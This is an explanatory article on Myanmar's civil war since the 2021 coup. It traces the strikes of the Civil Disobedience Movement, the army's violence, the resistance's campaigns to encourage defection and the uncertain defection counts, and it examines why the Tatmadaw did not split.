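# Myanmar's civil war since the 2021 coup: armed resistance against an army that did not split

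## The army, the 2021 coup and the strikes against it

The civil war in Myanmar, formerly Burma, grew out of the coup of 1 February 2021, in which the country's armed forces overthrew an elected government. The army, the police and pro-military village militias are fighting a parallel government of ousted politicians, many armed groups that civilians founded after the coup, and several older armies of the ethnic minorities. Civilians first resisted without guns. Hundreds of thousands of state employees went on strike, crowds marched in almost every town, and for some months the new rulers could barely keep hospitals or banks open. But the army did not split, which makes Myanmar a hard case for the old idea that a government falls once enough of the people who carry out its orders refuse. It remains an open question what a population can still do when the soldiers keep obeying.

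### An army with its own share of the state

Myanmar's armed forces call themselves the Tatmadaw, but opponents often call them Sit-Tat, which simply means "military". According to *Transforming Civil-Military Relations* (Croissant, 2021), soldiers have governed Myanmar for longer than any other country since the Second World War. They ruled directly from 1962 to 1974 and from 1988 to 2010. From 1974 to 1988 and from 2010 to 2015, former commanders held the top posts as civilians.

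Before the generals last withdrew from government, they drafted the 2008 constitution to preserve the army's power. It gives the military a quarter of the seats in parliament and requires more than three quarters of the members to approve an amendment, so civilian members cannot change it without the army's consent. The commander-in-chief chooses the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and the home affairs ministry controls the police. Only military courts can try soldiers. Neither parliament nor the ordinary courts may look into the army's businesses, and Croissant writes that the army also takes the largest share of the country's economic resources. He describes it as in effect a fourth branch of government. With its own judges, ministers and income, the army can go on for a long time without the goodwill of civilians, which the strikers withdrew in 2021.

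### The Bamar centre and the armies around it

The Bamar, or Burmans, are the country's majority ethnic group. Most are Buddhist, and most live in the central lowlands. The northern part of those lowlands, the dry zone, covers much of the Sagaing, Magway and Mandalay regions. For decades the army fought its wars elsewhere, in the hills and border country of seven states named after minorities: Kachin, Shan, Kayah (or Karenni), Karen, Mon, Chin and Rakhine.

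At the time of the coup Crisis Group's *The Cost of the Coup* (2021) counted some twenty ethnic armed groups fighting for rights and autonomy, besides several hundred militias loosely aligned with the military. A few of these armies matter throughout the war:

- The United Wa State Army, the largest, had 20,000 to 30,000 well-equipped troops and ran its own territory on the Chinese and Thai borders. It stayed out of the crisis.
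- The Kachin Independence Army, the armed wing of the Kachin Independence Organisation in the far north, had kept a shaky ceasefire since mid-2018.
- The Karen National Union, on the Thai border, has fought the state since shortly after independence in 1948, with a ceasefire in the decade before the coup.
- The Arakan Army, in Rakhine State on the west coast, had fought the Tatmadaw for two years until an informal truce in November 2020, and wanted the kind of autonomy the Wa enjoy.
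- The Ta'ang National Liberation Army comes from the Ta'ang people of the northern Shan hills.
- The Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army comes from Kokang, a Chinese-speaking district on the border with China. With the Arakan and Ta'ang armies it forms the Three Brotherhood Alliance.
- The Karenni forces of Kayah State were small before the coup and grew quickly after it.
- The Chin forces, in the hills along the Indian border, were likewise small and likewise grew.

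Rakhine State is also the home of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority to whom Myanmar denies citizenship. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of massacre, rape and arson there that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice, the UN's top court, estimates that about 10,000 Rohingya died, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). Soldiers burned all or part of 392 villages. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it has found any state responsible for the crime. At the time of the 2021 coup, soldiers had carried out orders of this kind against a despised minority only four years before, but nobody yet knew whether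 they would do the same in Bamar cities.

### The coup

In the election of 8 November 2020, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won 83 per cent of the elected seats and the army's own party won 7 per cent. Even with the quarter of seats reserved for the military, the pro-army bloc came to only about 30 per cent of parliament, which chooses the president. Crisis Group's *Responding to the Myanmar Coup* (2021) concludes that the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had no route left to the presidency that many believed he wanted, and that the generals could not accept a second term under Suu Kyi. The generals alleged massive fraud without evidence.

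Early on 1 February, hours before the new parliament was to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and other party leaders, and the army cut the internet. Myint Swe, a former general whom the military had nominated as vice president, then took over as acting president and declared a state of emergency, which gave all legislative, executive and judicial power to Min Aung Hlaing. The generals invoked the 2008 constitution but did not meet its conditions for replacing a president. They promised a new election within a year.

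Min Aung Hlaing ruled first through the State Administration Council, a junta formed the day after the coup, and from July 2025 through its successor, the State Security and Peace Commission. EFE's *El líder golpista Min Aung Hlaing jura como presidente de Birmania* (2026) reports that the junta dissolved on 10 April 2026, when he took the oath as president of a nominally civilian government. AP's *Myanmar military chief who led 2021 army takeover takes presidency* (2026) describes the election that preceded his presidency as widely criticised.

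### The strikes

The strikes began in hospitals. A doctor in Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State, seems to have been the first state employee to stop work, and on 2 February staff at about forty hospitals, medical institutes and COVID-19 testing centres announced that they would stop work indefinitely. This began the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), in which state employees refused to work under the coup leaders. Its early history comes largely from *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar's Post-Coup Era* (2021), published anonymously by New Mandala. In the first days, staff were missing from nearly 100 government hospitals but most civil servants were still working, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Teachers, students join anti-coup campaign as hospital staff stop work*.

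The strike then grew along with the street protests. Teachers, railway workers, electricity staff, customs agents and bank clerks walked out. So did many ward administrators, the lowest-level state officials, some of whom hung a "CDM office" sign on a locked door. On 22 February a one-day general strike brought the cities to a standstill, and in early March labour organisations called on all workers to stay on strike until democracy returned, as Education International's *General strike shuts down Myanmar* (2021) reported.

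The railways, the international airports and much of the border trade stopped. By mid-March only a third of hospitals were fully working, according to *Myanmar in the Streets*, an article from the United States Institute of Peace. Crisis Group thought the strikes at the banks mattered most. Staff were out at private banks, state banks and the central bank, so payrolls and transfers between banks barely functioned, and firms could not make or collect payments. Container lines suspended services because the ports had stopped working. The regime threatened to fine or nationalise private banks that stayed shut, but the banks could not make their clerks come to work, and the threat gave depositors another reason to withdraw their money.

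The number of people who took part is less certain than the effects. The National Unity Government (NUG), the parallel government that ousted legislators and their allies formed in April 2021, claimed in August that almost 410,000 civil servants had joined. New Mandala compares this with a workforce of about one million, whereas USIP had written in the spring that a majority of nearly 1.4 million were taking part. These accounts conflict, and The Irrawaddy's *Over 400,000 Myanmar Civil Servants Still on Strike Against Military Regime* (2021) cautions that nobody knows exactly how many civil servants the country has. As a party to the conflict, the NUG also had good reason to give a high figure.

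In early May the teachers' federation estimated that 60 per cent of 35,000 university and college staff and 27 per cent of 450,000 school staff were on strike. Later that month it said the regime had suspended 19,500 university and college staff (56 per cent) and 125,900 school staff (28 per cent). The two sets of figures agree closely, but this is only a modest check because both come from the federation. Although only about a quarter of school staff were on strike, the stoppage and a boycott by parents left about 90 per cent of pupils unenrolled in June.

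Strikers lived on donations. A committee of ousted legislators paid some of them 50,000 to 100,000 kyat a month, much of it from Myanmar people abroad, and neighbours pooled money to support others. A "social punishment" campaign published the names and photographs of people who kept working, and a few of its targets received death threats or were murdered. The regime dismissed strikers, drove about 1,000 railway workers and their families out of state housing, and charged at least 600 health workers under a law carrying up to three years in prison. When a third wave of COVID-19 struck in June, the public health system had collapsed. The health workers' strike, which had been the most effective, was now harming the coup's opponents, and some doctors and nurses went back to work. By late July the regime was still short of people to run utilities and collect taxes, Taipei Times (2021) reported,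 but it had become hard to tell who was on strike, who had lost their job and who was ill.

### What the strikers expected of soldiers and police

Thida, a university lecturer using a pseudonym, explained the strike's logic to AFP in February, in a report that The Jakarta Post published as *Myanmar's civil servant strikes start to bite* (2021). She argued that the military had to show it could manage the country and would fail without civil servants. Soldiers and police are also state employees, and the hope was that enough of them would refuse to serve too. Some early signs were encouraging. Two brothers in the police joined the CDM on 2 February, and pictures of policemen marching with demonstrators circulated worldwide. Protesters also tried to sway the soldiers and police facing them, as well as their families. The social punishment lists included officers' relatives, a tactic that relied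 on officers being capable of shame.

Past cases seemed to show that a strike had a better chance of success than a rebellion. USIP pointed to the Philippines in 1986, where nuns carrying statues of the Virgin Mary stopped government tanks. *Dismantling the Junta from Within*, by the International Republican Institute, another American body, adds Indonesia and Chile as places where defections by the security forces proved pivotal. Croissant cites a study he and a colleague made of 29 transitions from military rule to democracy between 1974 and 2010, none of which came about through armed insurrection. These are analysts' reasons, and it is unclear how many strikers had such cases in mind.

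The precedents fitted Myanmar badly, however. In Indonesia, by Croissant's own account, President Suharto had turned a military regime into a personal one and divided his officers into winners and losers, so in 1998 senior commanders could abandon him while preserving the army. In Myanmar the army was the government, so an officer who turned against the government also turned against the institution that housed and paid him. Myanmar's own history was also discouraging, since soldiers had crushed the uprising of 1988 and the monk-led protests of 2007 had failed.

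The strike stopped trains, payments and lessons, which the generals needed to govern, but it cut off very little of what the army needed to fight. The Tatmadaw makes most of its own light weapons and ammunition, and its soldiers live on guarded bases with their families.

### The shootings and the turn to arms

In most places the security forces let the first marches pass. Crisis Group suspected that the generals were waiting for people to run out of food and cash. But in Naypyitaw, the capital, security forces shot a nineteen-year-old woman in the head on 9 February, and she died ten days later. On 20 February soldiers and police raided a shipyard in Mandalay to break a strike, fired on the crowd that came to protect the workers, and killed two people.

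After that there were killings almost every day. At least 18 protesters died on 28 February, at least 25 on 3 March and at least 81 on 14 March. The deadliest day was 27 March, Armed Forces Day, when the generals held a parade in Naypyitaw and their troops killed at least 158 unarmed people elsewhere, including 14 children. On 9 April soldiers attacked protesters' barricades in the town of Bago, and the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Myanmar rights group, counted at least 82 dead. These counts come from rights groups, activists and local reporters, and they are minimums. By late August New Mandala put the total at more than 1,000.

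The army did much of this with its Light Infantry Divisions, the shock troops of its wars against the minorities. It moved them into schools, hospitals and monasteries in the main cities. Truckloads of men arrived in residential streets after midnight and fired into houses. State television warned protesters that they could be shot in the head or back. By the end of March it was clear that most units would fire on Bamar crowds as well, a question 2017 had left open. The terror thinned out the marches but did little to revive the economy. Crisis Group noted that many people in Yangon now stayed away from work because they were afraid to leave the house.

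Protesters had begun with homemade shields and barricades. A few moved on to slingshots and petrol bombs, and by late March at least several hundred had travelled to the territory of five ethnic armies for military training. Karen National Union fighters were already escorting marches, and the Kachin were attacking army bases, though it was unclear whether this was to support the protesters. The Arakan Army, by contrast, was talking to the regime, which took it off the terrorist list on 11 March. In May the NUG announced an armed wing, the People's Defence Forces.

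Crisis Group saw no reason at the time to think the regime was in danger of defeat. Analysts then usually estimated that the Tatmadaw had 300,000 to 350,000 personnel. Few ethnic armies could attack in the lowlands, and the generals could always make separate deals to keep some of them from fighting. USIP still hoped that support from the ethnic armies would help protesters stay nonviolent, but acknowledged that long repression tends to erode nonviolent discipline, as it did in Myanmar.

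### Defection, desertion and surrender

Once there was an armed opposition to join, how soldiers left the army began to matter. Defection means leaving the security forces to join the opposition or side with it openly. Captain Lin Htet Aung, one of the first army officers to defect, then helped other soldiers join the CDM. Desertion means leaving without joining the other side. A policeman who crossed into India in March 2021 to avoid firing on protesters, and then stayed out of the conflict, was a deserter. Surrender means giving up to an enemy in battle, alone or as a unit, as the garrison of Laukkai, the main town of Kokang, did in January 2024. A soldier can surrender without changing his loyalty, and can return to his army if his captors release him.

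Soldiers had long deserted from the Tatmadaw. But Helene Maria Kyed, a Danish researcher who has studied the soldiers who left, told the podcast Insight Myanmar, in an interview that Mizzima published, that the army had never seen mass defections before 2021 and that Burmese has no word for defection.

Early counts tend not to separate police who only quit from those who joined the resistance. New Mandala reports that more than 880 of the country's 84,000 police had "defected" by the first week of March. Crisis Group, which put the number at some 800 a few weeks later, describes officers who had resigned, joined the CDM or left the country. Both figures are about 1% of the force. Every departure shrank the police, but officers who joined the resistance also brought it their training and whatever they knew about their old units.

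## The campaign to win soldiers over, and how few came

When protesters called on soldiers to join them in February 2021, those who wanted to had nowhere obvious to go. The army would treat them as cowards and traitors, and much of the public saw all soldiers as taking part in the killing. Over the following months, former officers, ethnic armies and the NUG gave them a way out and somewhere to live. According to New Mandala's *Defection and revolution in Myanmar*, no earlier resistance movement in the country had deliberately invited soldiers to join. The article draws on research by Kyed and Ah Lynn, an independent researcher from Myanmar, who followed the defectors online for a year from May 2021.

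### How defection became a policy

The Karen National Union was among the first groups to try to win soldiers over. In March 2021 its Fifth Brigade posted a video, which went viral, of six captured soldiers calling for the fall of the dictatorship. A Karen spokesman said the union would treat the six as members of the CDM rather than as men who had surrendered. They could live in Karen territory, and other soldiers were welcome to join them. Prisoners' statements on camera are poor evidence of what soldiers thought, but soldiers who saw the video learned that an enemy of many decades was offering them a place to live.

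Two captains then spoke publicly from hiding. Nyi Thuta, who had written speeches for Min Aung Hlaing in the army's propaganda unit, left on 28 February (VOA, 2021). In The Diplomat's *Can Defections Take Down Myanmar's Military* (2021), he said he could not watch soldiers and police attack protesters. Lin Htet Aung, 29, left an infantry battalion in eastern Shan State about a month later. On Facebook and Telegram, the two men urged soldiers to leave and civilians to welcome them. Lin Htet Aung led a group called People's Embrace, and Nyi Thuta led People's Soldiers, which was renamed People's Goal in 2022. New Mandala dates both groups to May 2021, although People's Goal says it was founded in March. By November, People's Soldiers claimed about 100 staff, many of them in border areas controlled by ethnic armies.

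The captains appealed to soldiers' disgust at the killing of civilians and to their grievances against their own officers. People's Goal's *Defecting to Myanmar's Spring Revolution* (2024) summarises some 54 online panels, where almost half the speakers were defectors, and describes officers who stole wages and rations and sold their regiment's fuel. The group believed defections would win the war, and it cites research in which resistance movements with substantial military defections were 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure doesn't show how much of the success the defections caused, because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

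On 23 August 2021 the NUG adopted defection as one of its revolutionary strategies, alongside armed defence and protest, and promised defectors and their families protection, material support and places in a future federal army. People's Embrace ran the scheme. The group vetted each applicant and gave those it accepted a registration code, which entitled them to a monthly allowance. Defectors had to denounce military dictatorship but did not have to support any party or fight.

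From April 2022 the NUG also paid cash to defectors who brought equipment. The Chinland Defence Force, a Chin armed group, was already doing this with some success. Radio Free Asia's *Dwindling junta defections pose challenge for Myanmar opposition*, a June 2023 commentary, cites three soldiers and four policemen who received $3,500 each that April for bringing weapons and ammunition.

### One captain's escape

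In *Military defections are dwindling but remain a valuable source of intel*, the journalist Allegra Mendelson describes how a captain she calls Ko Thet deserted. He had joined the army for an education and become an aircraft engineer, but as a member of an ethnic minority he felt like an outsider among Bamar officers. He had wanted to desert since 2016 but was too frightened to try until after the coup, when so many others wanted to leave that he saw his chance. His mother told him to contact People's Embrace on social media, and in September 2021 the group helped him slip away from his base in eastern Bago Region. He eventually reached Kayin State, the Karen area on the Thai border.

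Applicants to People's Embrace then had to prove who they were. Lin Htet Aung told Mendelson that they gave their serial number, enlistment date and an account of how they had left, and showed photographs and video from inside their compound. The group turned away anyone who was evasive. Those it accepted were not trusted immediately, and another captain, whom People's Goal quotes, said his hosts told him nothing important for quite some time. Ko Thet became a sniper in the Cobra Column, a unit jointly commanded by the NUG and the Karen National Union. He also taught fighters and civilians how different aircraft operate and how far they can reach.

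Zwe Mahn, an army sniper, had watched soldiers beat villagers they suspected of contact with the People's Defence Forces. In Myanmar Now's *The army sniper who put Myanmar's dictatorship in his sights*, he describes getting away on the pretext of needing leave to have his leg treated, and not going back. Men with children had to plan for longer. Progressive Voice, a Myanmar advocacy group, carries the story of Thin Aung Htwe, whose family prepared for nearly four months. Every day he had his two children practise walking so that they would be strong enough for the journey from Yangon to resistance territory.

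People's Embrace says it helped about 2,500 soldiers leave. The other soldiers who left walked out on their own or went straight to an ethnic army or a People's Defence Force, which is one reason nobody has a complete list.

### How many left

Most of the figures come from the NUG or from the defectors' own groups. Lin Htet Aung gave an early figure in Myanmar Now's *Roughly 800 soldiers have fled the military since the coup, says defector*. DIIS, the Danish institute where Kyed works, published an estimate later that year in *Defecting soldiers are a significant symbolic blow to Myanmar's military rule* (2021). USIP gave estimates it called conservative in *The Myanmar Military's Institutional Resilience*, written after the army lost the city of Lashio in 2024. For the later years, MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Military News Updates* (2025) carried a count by People's Goal, and the broadcaster DVB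 (2026) published the NUG defence ministry's totals in a Burmese-language report on the army's losses.

| Period | Number | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup to June 2021 | about 800 | soldiers who joined the CDM | Lin Htet Aung, in Myanmar Now |
| Coup to November 2021 | about 2,000 | soldiers who defected | DIIS |
| Coup to February 2023 | 3,236 and 9,091 | soldiers and police in the NUG's scheme | NUG, in Radio Free Asia |
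| Coup to late 2023 | over 15,000 | soldiers, police and militia together | People's Goal |
| Coup to May 2024 | about 4,000 and 10,000 | soldiers and police registered with the NUG | New Mandala |
| Coup to the second half of 2024 | 5,800 and 15,000 | defections and desertions | USIP |
| January to early September 2025 | 2,029 | defectors, men who surrendered and prisoners | People's Goal, in MoeMaKa |
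| July 2024 to August 2026 | 3,874 and about 20,000 | defectors and deserters | NUG, in DVB |

Police make up most of the largest defection totals. BNI's *Number of Military defectors on the rise in September* reported the NUG's announcement in September 2023 that more than 14,000 soldiers and police had defected, but no more than about 4,000 of them can have been soldiers. Mendelson's figure of roughly 10,000 defections from the military by October 2022 almost certainly includes police too, because the NUG claimed only 3,236 soldiers four months later. The 10,000 police in the 2024 count were about 12 per cent of a force of 84,000, a much larger share than the army lost. The regime could absorb the loss of police more easily because soldiers did most of its fighting.

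The counts also depend on who could record a departure. The NUG registers people who apply to it. It published no evidence for its 2023 total, which was higher than People's Embrace's, and it has an interest in a high number. USIP does not explain how it reached its estimates, and its 5,800 may include men who never registered. Deserters are even harder to count because they have no reason to report to anyone. The army's own rolls may also be wrong. Defectors told People's Goal that officers often fail to report missing men so they can keep collecting the men's pay.

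People's Goal's count of 2,029 for 2025 combines defectors with men who surrendered and prisoners of war, some of them new conscripts. CFR's *Myanmar's Junta Forces Are Gaining Back Ground, Presaging a Long-Term Quagmire* cites this count after referring to "massive defections", but the count does not show how many of these men had changed sides. Prisoners may still be loyal to the army. *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that in January 2026, 80 captured soldiers broke out of a prison in Kayah State with stolen weapons and crossed into Thailand, which handed them over to the Myanmar authorities.

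The NUG's latest totals cover only about two years, so the figure of 3,874 defectors does not replace the earlier 4,000. Adding it to USIP's 5,800 could count some defectors twice, because the two periods overlap in 2024. The NUG says that most of the 20,000 deserters were new conscripts.

USIP's estimates are the most useful for judging roughly what share of the army left before conscription changed it, because they separate defection from desertion. USIP estimates that 5,800 soldiers defected to the resistance and 15,000 deserted without joining it, or between two and three deserters for every defector. Estimates of the army's size vary widely. The defectors equal 2.9 per cent of an army of 200,000 and 1.7 per cent of one of 350,000. Including the deserters raises these shares to 10.4 and 5.9 per cent. These men left over more than three years while the army went on recruiting, so it was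 never short of all of them at once.

### Why the flow slowed

About 8,000 of the 10,000 defections in Mendelson's total took place in 2021. Defections by soldiers alone seem to have slowed a little later. DIIS's *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup*, which introduces a collection of defectors' memoirs, puts the total number of soldiers who had defected at 2,000 in November 2021 and more than 3,000 in 2022. By February 2023 the total had reached only 3,236. IRI estimates that the rate dropped from a peak of about 100 a month in 2021 to about 10 a month by late 2022. Its 2021 figure looks too low, since 2,000 soldiers in nine months is more than 200 a month, but its figure for late 2022 fits the counts.

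By then the army was working harder to stop soldiers leaving, threatening them and their families. Conditions on the resistance side also discouraged defection. Many early defectors had hoped for asylum in a third country and did not get it, and those who stayed in resistance areas were often poor and in danger from air strikes. The ethnic armies provided food, health care and huts in camps, but without foreign money they could not meet the need, and many defectors moved on to India or Thailand. A Karen colonel who dealt with some of the 300 or more defectors in his organisation's care told Mendelson there were too many mouths to feed. Radio Free Asia points out that the NUG had to find money for former soldiers while its own supporters were living in squalor. Most foreign donors regarded payments to defectors as military aid and refused to make them.

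Some soldiers may also have thought themselves too guilty to defect safely, because the NUG says that anyone who committed serious crimes in the army must be punished. An official working on the issue told a People's Goal panel that victims could not just be asked to forgive, but that punishment alone would give soldiers no incentive to defect. Radio Free Asia urged the NUG to decide how far an amnesty would go and tell the troops clearly. It added that videos of resistance fighters mistreating captured militiamen would make others less willing to surrender.

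The reasons for leaving changed as well. In March 2021 Captain Tun Myat Aung of the 77th Light Infantry Division picked up spent cartridges from a Yangon street and realised that soldiers had been firing live rounds at people. The Japan Times (2021) reports that he slipped off his base days later. Most of the early defectors whom Kyed and Ah Lynn studied gave similar moral reasons, often along with anger at how the army treated its own men. They had chosen to speak publicly and needed civilians to accept them, so they may have said less about other motives. The coup also gave Ko Thet, an unhappy officer who had wanted to leave for five years, an opportunity to do so.

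In 2023 more frontline soldiers began to defect as the resistance advanced. New Mandala reports that people saw these men as driven more by exhaustion and fear of dying than earlier defectors had been. The NUG, the ethnic armies and earlier defectors argued over whether to trust soldiers who had served through two years of killings and left once their side was losing. Each defection left the resistance with one fewer soldier to fight, but a man who had left out of fear could change sides again if the army seemed to be winning.

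By 2026 people were also surrendering to the army. DVB's *Surrenders in Bago and Sagaing regions* (2026) lists several surrender ceremonies. The largest was in March in Mandalay, where the regime said 506 members of the People's Defence Forces had come over. Opponents dismissed this as propaganda. Bo Nagar, a resistance commander in Sagaing, had once told Mendelson that his group used about ten former soldiers as trainers. He surrendered in February, and the NUG said its forces had been trying to arrest him on allegations that included murder.

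### Why the departures did not become a split

In 2021 Asialink's *Could defections threaten the survival of Myanmar's military regime* argued that a few thousand defectors could not endanger security forces of some 400,000 unless senior officers and major combat units also defected. Neither defected in large numbers. Lin Htet Aung told Mendelson that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 defectors in his group's count had been captains or higher. An earlier report, VOI's *Former Military Regime Captain Says 1,500 Troops Defected, Joined Civil Disobedience Movement*, says he spoke of hundreds of majors, which conflicts with his later figure and is probably a mistake.

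According to New Mandala, the only large group to change sides together by May 2024 was the Karenni National People's Liberation Front, a militia in Kayah State that had been allied with the army and joined the resistance in 2023. A militia can probably change sides more easily than an army battalion, because its men answer to their own leaders, who can take most of them along. New Mandala treats the mass surrenders of army units that began in late 2023 separately from defection. But the Karen National Union described three lieutenant-colonels who surrendered to it as the highest-ranking defectors since the coup, according to Myanmar Now's *Army Defectors*. Another lieutenant-colonel, who had deserted in February 2022, returned to the army and appeared in a propaganda video telling soldiers not to leave.

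According to USIP's analysis, a soldier had to believe that the regime was losing or that its conduct was intolerable, reach the resistance without being discovered, and expect decent treatment and a bearable life when he arrived. Some privates could meet these conditions. Battalion commanders held back because they had more to lose and had to fear punishment by the resistance as well as reprisals against their families.

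Soldiers who left one at a time also took away the people who might have turned a unit. A dissident captain who had gone to Kayin State could send messages to his old comrades, but he no longer commanded anyone. Some dissidents therefore stayed and passed on information. Lin Htet Aung said he was in touch with as many as 100 serving soldiers in a month. In mid-2022, Karen fighters captured two outposts using what defectors had told them about the layouts and garrisons. But secret informants had to keep obeying orders to avoid discovery. A serving captain joked in Myanmar Now that if everyone who wanted to desert could, only the commander-in-chief and the flagpole would remain. Even if he was right, soldiers had no safe way to find out how many others wanted to leave.

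The soldiers who did leave added little to the resistance's own strength. In June 2021 Lin Htet Aung said that about three quarters of the first 800 defectors were ready to fight the regime. By the time of Mendelson's report, the NUG estimated that only 500 of all defectors had joined the armed resistance. Many groups were wary of using them. The Karenni Nationalities Defence Force, for example, usually kept its 20 or so defectors away from the front and had most of them check for landmines.

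One battalion seems to have come closer to collective disobedience. According to a Karen colonel, a prisoner told his Karen captors that the whole unit no longer wanted to fight and had stopped listening to its commander. The prisoner is the only source for this claim. The army replaced the commander and, as far as Mendelson could tell, regained control of the battalion.

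## What kept the army together

Most soldiers stayed in an army that took part of their pay, ordered them to fire on civilians and, from late 2023, lost one battle after another. Privates and junior officers seem to have stayed mainly because leaving was dangerous for them and their families. Commanders also had rank and money to lose, and the generals feared what a split would do to the army. The evidence is one-sided because most insiders who have described the army are soldiers who left it. Frontier Myanmar's *The military elephant in the room* (2026) calls the armed forces "hardly understood" and says scholars have largely neglected them.

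### Families, surveillance and transfers

Many front-line soldiers have families living on army bases elsewhere, whom USIP describes as hostages. The army keeps them in barracks, pays the soldier's salary to them instead of to him, and punishes them if he defects. A private who deserts an outpost in Chin State therefore risks his wife's income and home, and perhaps her freedom. To protect her, he has to get her off the base first. According to Asialink, most of the soldiers who had defected by October 2021 seemed to be young, unmarried men from the ranks. This is some evidence that the threat to families deters defection, but it is only suggestive because armies have many young, unmarried privates anyway.

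Surveillance makes an escape harder to plan, because a soldier who messaged a defectors' group could not be sure who else would read it. Selth (2026) writes in *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs* that since the coup the military has relied more on both informers and technical means to monitor its own forces as well as civilians. Zin Yaw, a captain who defected, says in Myanmar Now's *Why thousands have left Myanmar's military* that the army would sentence a captured defector to death, and would more likely shoot one who had taken his gun. A 21-year-old private who surrendered near Loikaw, the capital of Kayah State, said the army had caught him during an earlier escape attempt and tortured him.

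The army also makes it harder for officers to defect with their units by moving them between posts regularly and without warning. A commander would need subordinates who trusted him with their lives, and he rarely stays in one post long enough to learn which of them do. In October 2021 The Irrawaddy reported that Brigadier General Phyo Thant, who commanded the army in Chin State and Sagaing, had lost his post for planning to defect with some of his officers. The command did not change sides, and Andrew Selth, writing for Asialink, doubted the story. It apparently came from ethnic insurgents, and the army had removed commanders for military failure before. According to the report, Phyo Thant had also delayed so that more people could join him. Selth thought such a plot would probably have leaked, since the intelligence services watch all senior officers closely.

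### Money, belief and guilt

An officer who defected gave up an income that depended on his post. Commanders could grow rich in their posts, which USIP traces to Ne Win, the general who ruled from 1962 to 1988 and gave regional commanders control of their areas. A senior appointment in effect let an officer profit from mining, seized land and crime there. In a 2015 article on why the army stayed in politics, Koo adds that lower ranks could get business licences and subsidised housing, and that for most people the army was the only way to rise in society.

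Ordinary soldiers mostly paid into the system. According to defectors who spoke to Myanmar Now in 2022, each soldier had to hold a stake of 1.5 million kyat in Myanma Economic Holdings, the army's conglomerate. That was more than ten months' wages for the lowest-paid, who earned 144,000 kyat a month. Anyone who refused got a warning and lost his chance of promotion, and some men paid a bribe of 500,000 kyat to get their money back. Soldiers also had to buy life insurance from a company owned by Min Aung Hlaing's son, which returned the premiums after five years without interest. Zin Yaw paid 25,000 kyat a month out of a salary of 360,000. The schemes angered soldiers, but deserters probably also lost their savings.

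The army also teaches its members that the country would fall apart without it. It says it defends the unity of the state, national solidarity and sovereignty, and protects the Bamar and Buddhism. Kapur and Ranjan (2025), in *The Military's Disposition to Intervene in Myanmar*, describe an institution that has long seen itself as the nation's sole guarantor of security. Radio Free Asia reported that in August 2026 the army's new commander was still describing the mass movements of 1988 and 2021 as unrest by saboteurs. A soldier who accepts this view will think that joining the opposition helps to destroy the country. Even a soldier who doubts it would be labelled a traitor if he defected. Zay Thu Aung, an air force captain, told Myanmar Now that he put off defecting because he knew it would disgrace him among the friends he had made over 18 years in uniform.

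The army's ethnic make-up strengthens this belief. The army broke along ethnic lines once, soon after independence. The British had recruited heavily among the Karen, whose rebellion in 1948 and 1949 severely weakened the army. According to Koo, purges of minority soldiers then left a Bamar core under Ne Win, with a shared identity and a single command. In 2021 that homogeneity could have worked against the generals, since Bamar soldiers were ordered to shoot at Bamar crowds, but most units obeyed.

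The effect of shared guilt is harder to measure. The Nation's *Myanmar's Army of Darkness*, written soon after the coup, draws on 20 years of interviews with victims, deserters and prisoners of war. It describes torture, arson and sexual violence in almost every conflict zone, with almost no one held to account. A soldier who has taken part in such crimes can expect protection only while the army holds power, and has good reason to fear the people whose villages he burned. But the same killings drove out many of the early defectors, so guilt probably held mainly those who had stayed through the first massacres. The World Court's genocide ruling of November 2026 concerned the state, not individual soldiers, though it may have made senior officers more afraid of a change of government.

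Soldiers' separation from civilians makes all of this more effective. Koo calls the army a total institution, meaning one that encloses almost all of its members' lives, and says decades of counterinsurgency taught soldiers to see citizens as potential enemies. In the fighting of 2023 and 2024, officers often cut their men off from their families and from news that the army was losing, according to CFR's *Myanmar's Army is Collapsing*. Such a soldier has little basis for judging whether the resistance might win or whether civilians would take him in.

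### The record of 1988 and 2007

The army had already put down national uprisings in 1988 and 2007 without splitting. Koo writes that it did not waver either time, though he gives no count of the soldiers who left. According to Asialink, desertions and defections usually followed major unrest, but never on the scale of 2021. The Nation found no major mutiny from below in 70 years of civil war, and reported that mid-ranking officers had challenged the leadership only once, in the 1970s.

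The 2007 uprising shows that the army could do without some of these mechanisms, at least briefly. Soldiers who were supposed to protect Buddhism suppressed protests led by monks. The leadership had also broken up the army's intelligence service in 2004, arresting its chief, General Khin Nyunt, whose power it feared, and imprisoning, dismissing or redeploying more than 3,000 of his officers. Selth writes that the protests convinced the generals they needed a strong intelligence service to watch the population, so they rebuilt it.

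Both uprisings were over within months, and soldiers who wanted to leave had few places to go. After 2021 the army had to keep soldiers in its ranks through years of war, while ethnic armies and the NUG offered refuge to those who left.

### Three layers under strain

USIP divides the army into the rank and file, mid-level officers and senior leaders, and finds that the war affected them differently.

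Morale largely broke down among the rank and file. By 2024 many soldiers were short of food in rural camps surrounded by resistance forces. One soldier said men from his battalion had disguised themselves as civilians to buy food from villagers. USIP judges that most soldiers had little wish to risk their lives for Min Aung Hlaing and had not joined the army to commit atrocities against fellow Bamar Buddhists. Defection, desertion and surrender were common at the front. Those who stayed did so largely out of fear for themselves and their families.

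Mid-level officers had been highly loyal until October 2023, when the Three Brotherhood Alliance launched its Operation 1027 offensive. Many battalions then surrendered, often after little resistance, and in 2024 the army lost a regional headquarters for the first time when Lashio, the seat of its Northeastern Command, fell. The regime arrested some commanders, including officers punished after the surrender of Laukkai. Yet USIP saw few acts of open disloyalty at this level, because most commanders still feared the resistance and reprisals against their families. Min Aung Hlaing also tried to win over mid-level officers by promoting more of them to major, the rank at which the real privileges begin. But this spread the benefits among more officers, and a major who would once have led 100 to 150 soldiers now usually led fewer than 50.

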